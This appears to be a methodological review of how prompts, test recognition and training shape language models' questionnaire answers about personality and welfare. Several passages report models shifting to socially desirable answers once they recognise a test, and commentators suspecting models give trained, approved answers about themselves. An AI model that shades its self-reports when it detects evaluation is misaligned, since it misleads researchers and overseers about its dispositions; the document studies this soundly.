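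The evidence on gating is mixed. A rose by 0.04 on average after assistant training, though it should have fallen if the training generally suppressed claims of distress. Larger assistants did have lower A scores (r = −0.42), while the correlation with size was weak before assistant training (r = +0.11). The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested on a new sample. The clearest individual example is Qwen3.5-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model whose A score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after assistant training.

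Part of the rise in B could be a stronger tendency to agree. After training, agreement with the distress items rose by 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the topic, but agreement with the reverse-keyed items about calm and self-control apparently also rose, by 0.22. If training raised agreement with every statement by 0.15, a scale with 20 forward-keyed and 4 reverse-keyed items would rise by (20 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.15)/24 = 0.10, which is half the observed increase in B.

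The answer format changed too. Models without assistant training rarely follow instructions, so the researchers forced them to output a valid number, while the assistants answered in an ordinary chat. The increase of 0.20 includes any effect of this change in format.

### Looking good on a test

Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues showed in 2024 that the prompt can strengthen social desirability bias in a single model. They gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of one, 20 or 100 questions, clearing the conversation between batches. When shown 20 or more questions at once, the models described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic.

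In an interview with Stanford HAI, Salecha said that the change began after about five questions. He compared it to an average person suddenly reaching the 90th percentile for extraversion, a move of about 1.3 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to the model recognising a personality test after a few questions. When they told a model at the start that it was taking one, the bias appeared immediately. Randomising the order of the questions and paraphrasing them made no difference, but reverse-keying them reduced the bias a little.

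The prompt can create a shared factor when the number of visible questions changes but the model stays the same. Suppose a researcher gives one model single questions in half of the runs and batches of 20 in the other half, and all the trait scores shift between the halves by 1.3 times the standard deviation found among people. If runs within each half vary as much as people do, any two traits will correlate at about 0.3, or −0.3 if one is neuroticism. Repeated runs of one model often vary less than people do, and if they vary half as much, the correlation rises to 0.63. A researcher who pooled these runs could easily mistake the result for a general factor of good adjustment.

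Using a fresh context for every item may not prevent this bias. Plisiecki and colleagues showed the models one item at a time, but their neutral prompt announced a psychometric questionnaire. According to Salecha and Eichstaedt, such an announcement is enough to trigger the bias. The other two framings also mentioned a psychometric questionnaire, so we can't tell from this study whether the first component would shrink without the announcement.

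An equation helps to show how the same reaction can produce factors in two different tables. Let P be 1 if the prompt reveals that this is a test and 0 if it doesn't. Let d(j) be how desirable it is to agree with item j, and s(m) how strongly model m shifts towards desirable answers on a test. The answer is then

X(m, j) = μ(j) + s(m)·d(j)·P + e(m, j).

When many models answer under one prompt, the covariance of items j and k is d(j)·d(k)·P²·var(s). When one model answers under many prompts, it is d(j)·d(k)·s(m)²·var(P). The first depends on how much models differ in their reaction to the test, and the second on how much prompts differ in revealing that it is a test. A study of 50 models under one fixed prompt could therefore find a large factor even though no single model's answers correlate under that prompt. If all models reacted equally strongly, the factor would not appear across models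 but could appear within each one as the prompt varied.

If a between-model factor comes from this reaction, it is only partly a property of the models. Training determines s(m), but the factor disappears if P is zero. A model that gave respectable answers whether or not it recognised a test would instead have a stable answering habit.

### What models know about the questionnaires

Models may recognise a test, since they clearly know something about psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* tested 21 models on four common questionnaires, covering the Big Five, values, moral concerns and dark traits. The models were bad at reciting items from their numbers, partly because some paraphrased and others refused. They were better at guessing a key word hidden from an item, getting it right 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 got 79%.

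The models were much better at identifying what an item measures. Their average F1 score, which combines how many items a model assigns to the right dimension with how many of its assignments are correct, was 0.95 out of 1. Many could also apply the scoring rules. GPT-5's estimates of how many points each answer earns, including on reverse-keyed items, were off by an average of only 0.02 points. When asked to answer in a way that would produce a particular score, it missed by 0.11.

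Some of this is understanding rather than memory. Anyone who knows what neuroticism means can tell that an item about worrying belongs to it, without having seen the questionnaire. Guessing a missing word is better evidence of memory, though ordinary language skill helps there too. Researchers could separate the two by also testing models on newly written items.

The distinction matters less than it seems for interpreting correlated answers. A model can produce a coherent profile and pass the reverse-keying test if it has learned which items measure neuroticism, which direction each is scored in, and that a good assistant should be calm.

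But models that can do this may not normally do it. Models that consistently used their knowledge of the scoring rules to aim for particular trait levels would not have shown the positive forward-reverse correlations that Meyer and colleagues found. This kind of recognition is therefore a better explanation for the unusually coherent profiles of some capable models than for the answers of the typical model in that panel.

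### Hiding what an item measures

If models give similar answers because they recognise what the items have in common, their answers should be less similar when the connection is harder to recognise. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* by rewriting questionnaire items so that it was less obvious what they measured. The models then answered items on the same trait or value less consistently.

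The paraphrases in the previous experiments may have had so little effect because they kept the meaning obvious. "Even little things can make me happy" is as plainly about happiness as the original sentence. Together, the results suggest that consistency depends less on an item's exact words than on whether a model can recognize what the item is about. However, disguising an item's target may also make the item a worse measure of it, so the drop in consistency is convincing evidence of recognition only if people still answer the rewritten items consistently.

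Song and colleagues also constructed profiles without asking models to describe themselves. They used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had completed questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. If a reply appealed more to people who scored high on a certain trait or value, the researchers linked it to that trait or value. A model's score for a trait was the average log-probability that it assigned to the linked replies:

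score(c) = average over questions of [average of log P(reply | question) over the replies linked to c].

A model gets a higher agreeableness score if it is more likely to produce replies linked to agreeableness, and it never sees the word or an answer scale. The researchers scored eight open models this way and compared how this method and questionnaires ranked the traits and values within each model. Two questionnaires on values agreed at 0.74 on average, and two on the Big Five at 0.77. Rankings from reply probabilities agreed with the questionnaires at only 0.28 to 0.31 on values and 0.11 to 0.26 on the Big Five. The models' tendency to score similarly on items about the same trait or value also disappeared in the reply probabilities.

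The individual figures are rough because each compares rankings of only five traits. For the largest Qwen 3 model, the reply profile agreed with one Big Five questionnaire at 0.90 and with the other at 0.05, while the two questionnaires agreed with each other at 0.21. The probability of a whole reply also depends on its length and phrasing, which could hide a weak trait. But adjusting for length didn't remove the gap between the methods. In people, questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement in the models.

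In this study, consistency means that one model gives similar scores to items about the same trait. It depends on the levels of the answers and can be measured from a single set of them, unlike a correlation across runs.

Song and colleagues also gave models demographic personas in the prompt. The questionnaire scores shifted much as they would between real groups of people, but the reply probabilities did not shift this way. A persona can therefore create a shared factor in a model's questionnaire answers that doesn't extend to the replies it is likely to give.

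### How changing the prompt could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change the prompt.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result | Property of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to claim inner experience | Ask for a typical human's answers | Models agree more, mainly on items about experience | The model, if its position holds whenever it answers as itself |
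| Gating of unsafe claims | Ask for a typical human's answers | Models that denied distress now report it | Both, because training sets the gate and speaking as itself activates it |
| Respectable answers on a test | Remove every sign of a test | Desirable traits fall and the shared factor weakens | Both |
| Respectable answers everywhere | Remove every sign of a test | Little changes | The model |
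| Recognising what an item measures | Disguise the items but keep the instructions | Items on the same trait agree less | Both, because it needs the model's knowledge and the cues in the prompt |

The most common of these changes is to ask for a typical human's answers. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, this shrank the spread between models to 40% of its size under the neutral prompt. The first three explanations all predict this result, so it doesn't help us choose between them. A model that answers for someone else doesn't have to say whether it has experiences, and it also has no reason to make itself look good.

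Asking the model about itself without the signs of a test would separate these explanations better. A researcher could put single statements about worry or laziness into otherwise ordinary conversations and compare the answers with those given under a prompt that announces a questionnaire. The shared factor should be about as large in both conditions if it mainly reflects claims about experience, but much weaker in the ordinary conversations if it comes from recognising a test.

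## What changes in the answers when only the prompt changes?

To find out how much prompt changes matter in general, beyond removing the signs of a test, researchers can use a crossed design. They write many versions of the prompt and give one model every scale in a battery under each version. They repeat each combination several times, with a fresh context for each item so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The model and the items stay the same, so a scale's scores can differ only because of the prompt or random sampling.

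### Splitting the variation into four parts

Suppose all the scores are in the same units, such as the average answer from 1 to 5 after flipping the reverse-keyed items. The score on scale s under prompt p in run r is then

Y(s, p, r) = μ + S(s) + P(p) + SP(s, p) + e(s, p, r)

where μ is the overall average. Each of the other terms has a variance, called a variance component. The components in this invented example add up to 1:

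| Source | Variance component | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, S | 0.50 | The model scores higher on some scales than on others under every prompt |
| Prompt, P | 0.20 | Some prompts raise or lower all the scales together |
| Scale by prompt, SP | 0.10 | Some prompts affect particular scales and reorder the profile |
| Residual, e | 0.20 | Runs under the same prompt give different scores |

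Suppose we estimate the components from five scales, ten prompts and four runs of each combination. The variance between runs of the same combination gives the residual, 0.20, and averaging the four runs reduces it to 0.05. After we remove each scale's average and each prompt's average from the table of averaged runs, the remaining variance is about 0.15. Subtracting 0.05 gives a scale-by-prompt component of about 0.10. The ten prompt averages have a variance of about 0.23, and subtracting 0.15/5 = 0.03 gives a prompt component of about 0.20. The five scale averages have a variance of about 0.515, and subtracting 0.15/10 = 0.015 gives a scale component of about 0.50.

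This method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that studies how well scores generalize to other conditions of measurement. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) applied it to language models that rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. They crossed 16 models with several prompts, seven aspects of teaching and many transcripts, and measured the gap between the ratings and how much the students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in that gap. Their analysis couldn't separate the interaction of all four factors from random noise. A study of self-reports with one run per combination would likewise be unable to separate the scale-by-prompt component from noise.

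### Scales can correlate while the profile stays stable

Suppose the model in the example answers two scales in one run under each prompt. Across prompts, the two scores have only the prompt component in common, so their covariance is 0.20. Each score has a variance of 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.50. The correlation between the scales is therefore 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and all of it comes from the prompt.

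Now average each scale over the ten prompts. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance between these averages that comes from lasting differences between the scales:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10/10 + 0.20/10) = 0.94.

It is also roughly the correlation we should expect between this profile and a profile from ten new prompts. The prompt component isn't in the formula because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the differences between scales.

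So the same answers can show both a shared factor induced by the prompt and a very stable profile. Neither figure can be inferred from the other. Setting the scale component to zero would reduce the coefficient to zero but leave the correlation at 0.40, while setting the prompt component to zero would reduce the correlation to zero but leave the coefficient at 0.94.

More runs can't replace more prompts. Under a single prompt, the coefficient can't exceed 0.83 (0.50/0.60) however many runs we average, because averaging doesn't remove that prompt's effect on the order of the scales. Averaging runs also makes the shared factor look stronger. With 20 runs per prompt, the correlation between scales rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though the prompts have the same effect.

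The 0.94 describes the shape of the profile, not its height. The score from a single run under a single prompt varies around the model's long-run average on that scale with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is as large as the standard deviation between the scales. We could therefore be confident that the model reports less neuroticism than agreeableness on average without knowing how much neuroticism it would report in the next conversation.

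A high coefficient also doesn't show that the profile is a trait, because the scale component includes fixed answering habits and the general appeal of the items. Testing other models as well helps separate out the appeal of the items, because researchers can then estimate how consistently one model's profile differs from the others, much as Kriegmair and Wulff did with ratings of words. But this comparison wouldn't remove the effect of an answering habit specific to that model.

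The prompt component can also miss a shared factor. If the terrible-week sentence raises neuroticism and loneliness by one point, lowers optimism and self-esteem by one point, and leaves trust unchanged, the average of the five scales stays the same. The whole effect then appears in the scale-by-prompt component, even though one sentence changed four scales. Researchers can avoid this by first reversing some scales so that a high score always means greater well-being, or by checking the correlations between scales as well as the components.

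### Subtracting each prompt's average

Subtracting the average of all the scales under each prompt creates a problem, even if it seems a simpler way to remove the shared factor. It forces the adjusted scores for each prompt to add up to zero, so if one scale is above the average, the others must be below it on balance.

Suppose that, apart from the shared factor, k scales vary independently with variance v. After the subtraction, each scale has a variance of v(1 − 1/k) and each pair has a covariance of −v/k. The correlation is therefore

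−1/(k − 1).

Subtracting the average across scales creates a negative correlation between otherwise unrelated scales. The correlation is −1 with two scales, −0.25 with five, and about −0.07 with 15. A researcher might therefore wrongly conclude that prompts which make a model more anxious also make it less trusting. If the shared factor affects some scales more than others, subtracting a plain average also leaves part of that factor in the data.

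### Choosing the prompts

The components apply only to the kinds of prompts the researcher sampled. A paraphrase keeps the request and changes the words, so it tests whether the score depends on wording. Asking the model to answer as a typical human changes the request. Assigning a persona goes further by changing whose answers the model should give. If a model reports more worry when told to answer as a nervous accountant, it has followed its instructions, so we shouldn't count the change as measurement error.

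It isn't always obvious whether a changed prompt still asks the same question. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave models three versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley to kill fewer people. The first asked whether diverting it was morally permissible, the second asked whether the model would do it, and the third turned the second into a story about a crashing aeroplane. They described most models as inconsistent across the three, but a model can judge an action permissible and choose not to do it without contradicting itself. Comparing the second and third versions is a better test because they were meant to pose the same choice. Qwen 2.5 72B chose to act in 100% of its answers to the second version but only 45.6% of its answers to the third, and GPT-4o went from 100% to 75.2%. Llama 3.1 70B chose to act every time in both.

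Mixing different kinds of prompt makes the result hard to interpret, since adding a few extreme personas to a set of paraphrases can multiply the prompt component. But using only one kind can make a profile look more stable than it is. Suppose that in our example 0.08 of the scale-by-prompt component comes from the framing and 0.02 from the exact wording. A researcher who tests ten paraphrases of one framing will calculate a coefficient of 0.96, but the coefficient for generalizing to other framings is only 0.83. Ten prompts with a different framing each would raise it to 0.94. It is better to write several paraphrases of each framing and estimate the two effects separately.

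Ten prompts are also too few to estimate precisely how much a model's average score varies from prompt to prompt. If prompt effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the variance between prompt averages runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it with ten prompts, and from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate with 50. The ten conditions that Meyer and colleagues tested would therefore give only a rough estimate of this variance for any one model.

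### Reversing the answer options

Some of the largest effects come from changes that don't alter the question. Schelb and colleagues tested this with the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 groups of four statements numbered from 0 to 3, where higher numbers mean more severe depression. They collected 5,250 answers from each model, enough for 250 complete questionnaires. They also reversed the options and renumbered them so that higher numbers meant less depression. They converted these answers back before scoring.

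With the answer options in the usual order, Qwen scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for mild mood disturbance, and Llama in the range for moderate depression. Reversing the options lowered GPT-4o mini's and Llama's scores enough to change their severity categories, while Qwen's score rose slightly. A habit of choosing later options or higher numbers would produce the drop, because it raises the depression score in the usual order and lowers it in the reversed one.

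The two versions therefore work like forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If a model scored 14 in one order and 8 in the other (invented figures), its average would be 11, and the habit would have raised one score by three points and lowered the other by three. Using both orders is especially useful for the Beck inventory, which has no reverse-keyed items. The average could still reflect other habits, but it would no longer depend on which order the researcher used.

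In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared how three kinds of change affected 17 models' answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They asked each item separately and counted how many answers stayed the same.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Items reworded with the same meaning | Most models fell within the human range |
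| Answer options in reverse order | Well below 1 for most models, and as low as 0.19 |
| "Your answer:" changed to "Your answer?" | Mostly 0.75 or higher |

The lowest value came from Qwen 2.5 7B on the sexism questionnaire. That questionnaire has six answer options, so two random choices would match about 17% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire. Each option kept its number in this experiment, so a preference for a position in the list could explain the changes, but a preference for high numbers wouldn't.

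Jung and colleagues had 150 people in the United States answer both versions of each reworded item. A model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among people. Most models passed on all three questionnaires, but the smallest Gemma models fell below the human range on the racism questionnaire in all five runs. Although the standard was lenient, this is good evidence that models respond to more than the exact words, and it fits the rewording results from the two-process study.

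The share of unchanged answers also combines effects that the crossed design separates. The share is zero whether the wording raises every answer by one point or raises half and lowers the other half. The models also answered at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. If the share is 0.75 after a change of punctuation, the changes in the other answers could therefore be mostly residual variation.

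### Prompts that describe the symptoms

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) used prompts to push scores in a chosen direction on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of 567 true-or-false statements that psychologists use to assess personality and mental disorders. The study focused on the test's 15 content scales, which include anxiety, depression, anger and low self-esteem.

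Each prompt began with one of 100 ordinary character descriptions, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising. The researchers then added a strong, weak or opposite description written for one of 15 scales. For depression, the strong version included a negative view of one's own prospects and abilities, the weak version included a passive attitude, and the opposite version included the sentence "I am a positive person". The researchers tested each model once on each of the 4,500 combinations of character and added description, and once on each of the 100 characters alone.

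In the large instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2 and Llama 3, the strong descriptions raised the relevant score in 98–100% of cases, and the opposite ones lowered it in 95–97%. Scores moved as intended about two percentage points less often in smaller models, and about four points less often in models without instruction tuning. Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to the values found in people.

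Vasiliuk and colleagues concluded that the MMPI is a valid way to assess personality traits in language models. Their experiment shows that the models can connect a description of depression with many statements about it, which requires a good understanding of the items. But those alphas appear to be calculated across answers from the different characters, so the correlations come from the prompts and not from a trait of the model's own.

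The accuracy figure also compares each scale only with the descriptions written for it. If a description of depression raised anxiety and low self-esteem just as much, it would still count as a success. Comparing each of the 45 descriptions with all 15 scales could show whether the prompts moved scales selectively or raised scores on all the unpleasant ones.

Personas don't always have strong effects. Schelb and colleagues gave models personas that consisted only of a title, such as Ms. or Mr., and a surname typical of one of five ethnic groups. Scores on a questionnaire about seeking gains and avoiding losses hardly differed between these personas but differed greatly between models. Even with the same model and scales, the prompt component would be tiny in a study that used names and huge in one that used the MindShift descriptions.

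### A well-being scale under six prompt versions

Tagliabue and Dung tested much less relevant changes in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They used a version of the 42-item Ryff well-being scale, adapted for AI systems, and asked every item in a fresh context. Each of four models completed the scale 20 times at temperature 0.7 under each of six prompt versions. Totals could range from 42 to 294, with higher totals meaning greater well-being. The average totals were:

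| Prompt version | Hermes 3 70B | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 160.7 | 177.7 | 170.3 | 210.0 |
| Put the reply in a code block | 165.2 | 204.0 | 190.6 | 212.6 |
| End each sentence with a maths symbol | 173.4 | 194.1 | 172.2 | 194.4 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | 182.9 | 199.1 | 175.0 | Too few answers |
| Rate an unrelated dialogue first | 167.3 | 198.7 | 202.2 | 253.1 |
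| Assume a dislike of cats | 154.7 | 195.5 | 198.0 | 235.7 |

The largest shift was in Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose average reported well-being rose by 43 points when the prompt first asked it to judge whether a conversation between two people was suitable for a newspaper. The rise is odd because the people in that conversation were confessing to self-doubt and a lack of control. Repeated runs with the same prompt varied much less, with standard deviations of about 3 to 12 points.

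By a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations, the prompt version accounts for about 82% of the variance in Claude Opus 4's total scores, 88% in Claude Sonnet 4's, 89% in Claude Sonnet 3.7's and 54% in Hermes 3's. Six versions are too few for precise figures, and Tagliabue and Dung chose them to be disruptive. Still, most of the variation in the Claude models' totals clearly came from instructions that had nothing to do with well-being.

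A change in how often the models chose the neutral option might explain these shifts. A model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to everything scores 168, and three of the four plain-prompt averages are within ten points of that. Tagliabue and Dung chose models that would answer, since most others refused up to 80–100% of the time, but they warn that the remaining models may still have avoided taking a position. Perhaps an extra task made some models less cautious about describing themselves, which would raise the total whatever the task was. Counting the neutral answers under each version would test this. A directional response bias can't explain the shifts, because half of the items are reverse-keyed and the bias would cancel.

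### How coherent were the answers?

Within each version of the prompt, the answers looked coherent. Tagliabue and Dung divided the items into six subscales of seven items each. A run passed if its answers had a standard deviation below 2 on at least four subscales. In almost every condition, nearly all the runs passed. The main exception was Hermes 3 with the flower emojis, where two thirds passed.

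The 20 passes in a row rule out pure guessing. Random answers would pass each subscale about half the time and a whole run roughly a third of the time, so 20 straight passes would be extremely unlikely. But the test can't distinguish a coherent view of oneself from a habit of hedging, because a run of 42 neutral answers passes perfectly.

Tagliabue and Dung suggest that the models may need a stable internal reference point to answer coherently without any memory of the other items, but similar totals from run to run don't require one. Under a fixed prompt, the model has the same probabilities for each answer every time, and much of the random variation cancels out when 42 separate answers are added. Claude Opus 4's standard deviation of 4.8 for the total is what we would get if each answer varied independently with a standard deviation of about 0.74. Agreement between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed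 items would be more interesting evidence if the answers were far from neutral. Claude Sonnet 3.7's total of 253 after the dialogue must reflect a lot of this agreement, since it averages 6.0 out of 7 per item after the reverse-keyed answers are flipped.

Tagliabue and Dung propose that the models have several coherent patterns of self-report and that small changes in the prompt switch the models from one pattern to another. They conclude that their scale doesn't track one stable welfare state.

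The same averages look more stable if we compare the models with each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest average under all five versions it answered, though its lead shrank to 0.3 points with the maths symbols. Hermes 3 had the lowest under four of the five. Across the four models and these five versions, differences between models account for about 70% of the variance in the averages. The prompt version accounts for about 9%, and the rest comes mainly from versions that affected some models more than others. So a model's score can change a lot while its rank among the models partly persists. Four models make this a very small test, and the lasting difference could be in how readily they take a position rather than in well-being.

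### Do newer models give steadier welfare reports?

Developers have begun to run similar checks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes tests of the model, Anthropic reports asking it to choose between two situations. In one, Anthropic would make a change to the model's circumstances that the model had suggested. In the other, the model would help a user or refuse a harmful request.

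Anthropic had each model make the same choices 30 times, changing the wording and the order of the options, and counted how often the answer differed from the model's usual one. This flip rate would be 50% for a model that chose at random. It was 8% for Claude Mythos Preview and below 24% for every model tested. Newer models were generally the most consistent.

Changing the framing had a larger effect. The table shows how often three models preferred a welfare change to saving a user a few hours of work:

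| Framing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 40% | 47% | 59% |
| Question said to come from the model welfare team | 45% | 80% | 83% |
| Added note that training may make models undervalue their welfare | 57% | 90% | 91% |

(In one place the card gives the last two figures for Claude Mythos Preview the other way round. The order used here is the only one consistent with Anthropic's statement that the ranking of the models never changed.)

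Anthropic's results show why paraphrases and framings need separate components. The flip rate alone suggests that Claude Mythos Preview had a firm preference, while the framings alone suggest that its preference depended heavily on who was asking. Both conclusions are partly right. The model's choice also depended on the alternative. Under the welfare-team framing, it chose the welfare change only 12% of the time when the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insulting message.

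The note about training also changes more than the wording, because it gives the model a reason to choose the welfare change. A higher rate could therefore mean that the model was suggestible or that it had considered a relevant argument. A more informative test would add an equally strong note for the opposite choice. If the model followed both notes, the shift would be weak evidence about its preferences.

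Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, conducted 259 manual interviews with two earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to its summary in the card, the model was much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on subjects related to AI welfare. *Section 5*, an unofficial online summary of the card's welfare chapter, reports that in Anthropic's automated interviews, Claude Mythos Preview was the most consistent of seven generations of models and the least affected by leading interviewers.

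Later models have given similarly steady reports. Anthropic describes the self-rated sentiment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as among the highest and most consistent of any model it has evaluated. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment as mildly positive and "highly consistent across repeated interviews". Repeating an interview is a weaker test than rewording it or leading the model towards another answer, because any effect of the unchanged prompt would also repeat.

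Training is another possible explanation for this consistency. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model, argues that the model had learned to give approved answers about itself. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi similarly suspects that Claude Opus 5 is better at giving the right answers to test questions. Claude Mythos 5.1's answers often include the caveat that it may answer positively only because it was trained to, though this caveat could also come from training.

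Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Eleos found that Claude Mythos Preview's statements about itself closely matched a section of the constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic also estimated which training examples most influenced the model's responses. When the model expressed uncertainty about its own experiences, the examples identified this way were often about that same uncertainty.

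But not every stable answer looks like one the developer wanted. Anthropic says it didn't directly train Claude Mythos Preview to want the changes it asked for, and according to *Section 5*, the model rated its feelings about its circumstances as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases. A disposition that comes from training can still be real, since training produces all of a model's dispositions. However, a trained habit of claiming to be content would persist when the prompt is reworded, just as a lasting tendency to be content would.

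## Does the same trait appear when another instrument or observer measures it?

A second measure of contentment might reveal a trained habit of claiming to be content, as long as the habit doesn't affect both measures. Researchers could use another questionnaire, make the model choose between statements, or have an observer rate its behavior.

### Putting traits and methods into one table

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations into one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In this invented example, people rate their own worry and loneliness, and a friend of each person rates them too:

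| | Worry, self | Loneliness, self | Worry, friend | Loneliness, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry, self | 1 | | | |
| Loneliness, self | 0.45 | 1 | | |
| Worry, friend | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1 | |
| Loneliness, friend | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1 |

The trait accounts for 49% of the variance in each score, the rater's general tendency to report problems for 25%, and noise for the rest. The two traits, worry and loneliness, correlate at 0.4. Two raters' scores for the same trait therefore correlate at 0.49. Scores for different traits correlate at 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.20 if they come from different raters, and at 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 if they come from the same rater.

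The two raters agree on each trait if the correlation between their ratings of it, 0.49, is well above zero. They also distinguish the traits if 0.49 exceeds the correlation between different traits rated by different people (0.20), which it does easily, and by the same person (0.45), which it barely does. If the rater's tendency supplied 36% of the variance instead of 25%, the same-person correlation would be 0.56. The raters would agree as well as before, but scores that shared only a rater would correlate more strongly than scores that shared only a trait.

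The matrix reveals an influence only if that influence differs between the methods. If another influence pushed all four scores in the same direction and supplied 20% of their variance in place of noise, every correlation would rise by 0.20 and every comparison would come out the same.

### One model as 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues applied this approach to 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023 preprint; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They used two instruments, the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory (BFI).

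The researchers created simulated respondents by varying the prompt. Each prompt told the model to answer in line with one of 50 short biographies, introduced the item with one of five phrases such as "Thinking about the statement", and ended with one of five versions of the answer scale. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations, each treated as one respondent with scores on both inventories. The researchers presented every item in a separate prompt and recorded the answer the model rated most probable. Differences between respondents therefore came from the prompts, not from sampling or earlier answers.

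Most of the biographies describe jobs, families and hobbies. One person, for example, gardens, travels, takes photographs and bakes pies. A few biographies state the trait almost directly, such as one about a person who is "usually very shy" and another about someone who rarely goes out because of depression and anxiety.

The next table shows the range of Cronbach's alpha across the five IPIP-NEO scales, then the average correlations between the two inventories. The averages for different traits use absolute values.

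| Model | Alpha | Same trait | Different traits | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B, without assistant training | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required two personality inventories to correlate at least 0.60 on the same trait, and required that correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B passed both tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the two inventories agreed well but didn't separate the traits enough to pass the second test.

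Besides the two inventories, the researchers gave the models 11 related scales, and the results often matched human research. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement. Agreement between questionnaires could come from common method bias, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts under 2,250 prompts, each of which set one trait at one of nine levels. Software trained on human posts then rated the personality in the text. Its ratings correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

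This is strong evidence that a capable model can portray a personality consistently, in prose as well as on a rating scale.

### What the shared personas leave open

This agreement is much weaker evidence about the model's own personality. The same model produced every row of data in each correlation, so a trait that stayed constant across rows could not contribute to the result. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.90 means that biographies that raised extraversion scores on one inventory also raised them on the other. The posts have the same limitation, because the prompt asking for extreme neuroticism came before both the questionnaire and the post.

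The two inventories also measure traits in very similar ways. Both use self-ratings, and the researchers deliberately gave them the same biographies and introductions, and parallel answer scales. Anything in the prompt that made a character sound generally pleasant could raise the agreeableness score on one inventory and the conscientiousness score on the other, which may partly explain why different traits correlated at 0.42.

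Rows that share a biography aren't independent. If the biographies cause most of the variation, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 1,250. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 would then run from about 0.83 to 0.94 instead of from 0.89 to 0.91.

To separate the effect of a persona from a model's trait, researchers need to cross several models with many personas. Write the score of model m under persona p on inventory i as

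Y(m, p, i) = μ(i) + M(m) + P(p) + MP(m, p) + e(m, p, i)

where M is the model's lasting level, P is the persona's effect on every model, and MP is its additional effect on one model. Suppose M has a variance of 0.10, P of 0.70, MP of 0.10 and the noise of 0.10. If one model answers both inventories under the same personas, they correlate at (0.70 + 0.10)/0.90 = 0.89. That is almost exactly GPT-4o's result, and M contributes nothing to it.

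Now suppose every model answers the first inventory under 25 personas and the second under 25 different ones, and we average each model's scores on each inventory. The two averages share only M, so across models they correlate at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20/25) = 0.93. The correlation would be zero if the models didn't differ in M. The study should also include prompts without a persona, because a model's average over many characters may not match how it describes itself by default. M would still include any answering habit that affects both inventories, so the test would be stronger if the second method differed more from the first.

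Serapio-García and colleagues found that median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 across three sizes of Flan-PaLM, but didn't noticeably increase on the IPIP-NEO. So the two inventories could rank biographies similarly on agreeableness without ranking the models similarly. Three related models are too few to settle this, though.

### Choosing between equally attractive statements

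In a forced-choice format, the model picks which of several statements fits it best instead of rating each one. A preference for high numbers then has much less effect on the trait scores. If the statements sound equally good, a tendency to pick good-sounding answers doesn't affect the choice either.

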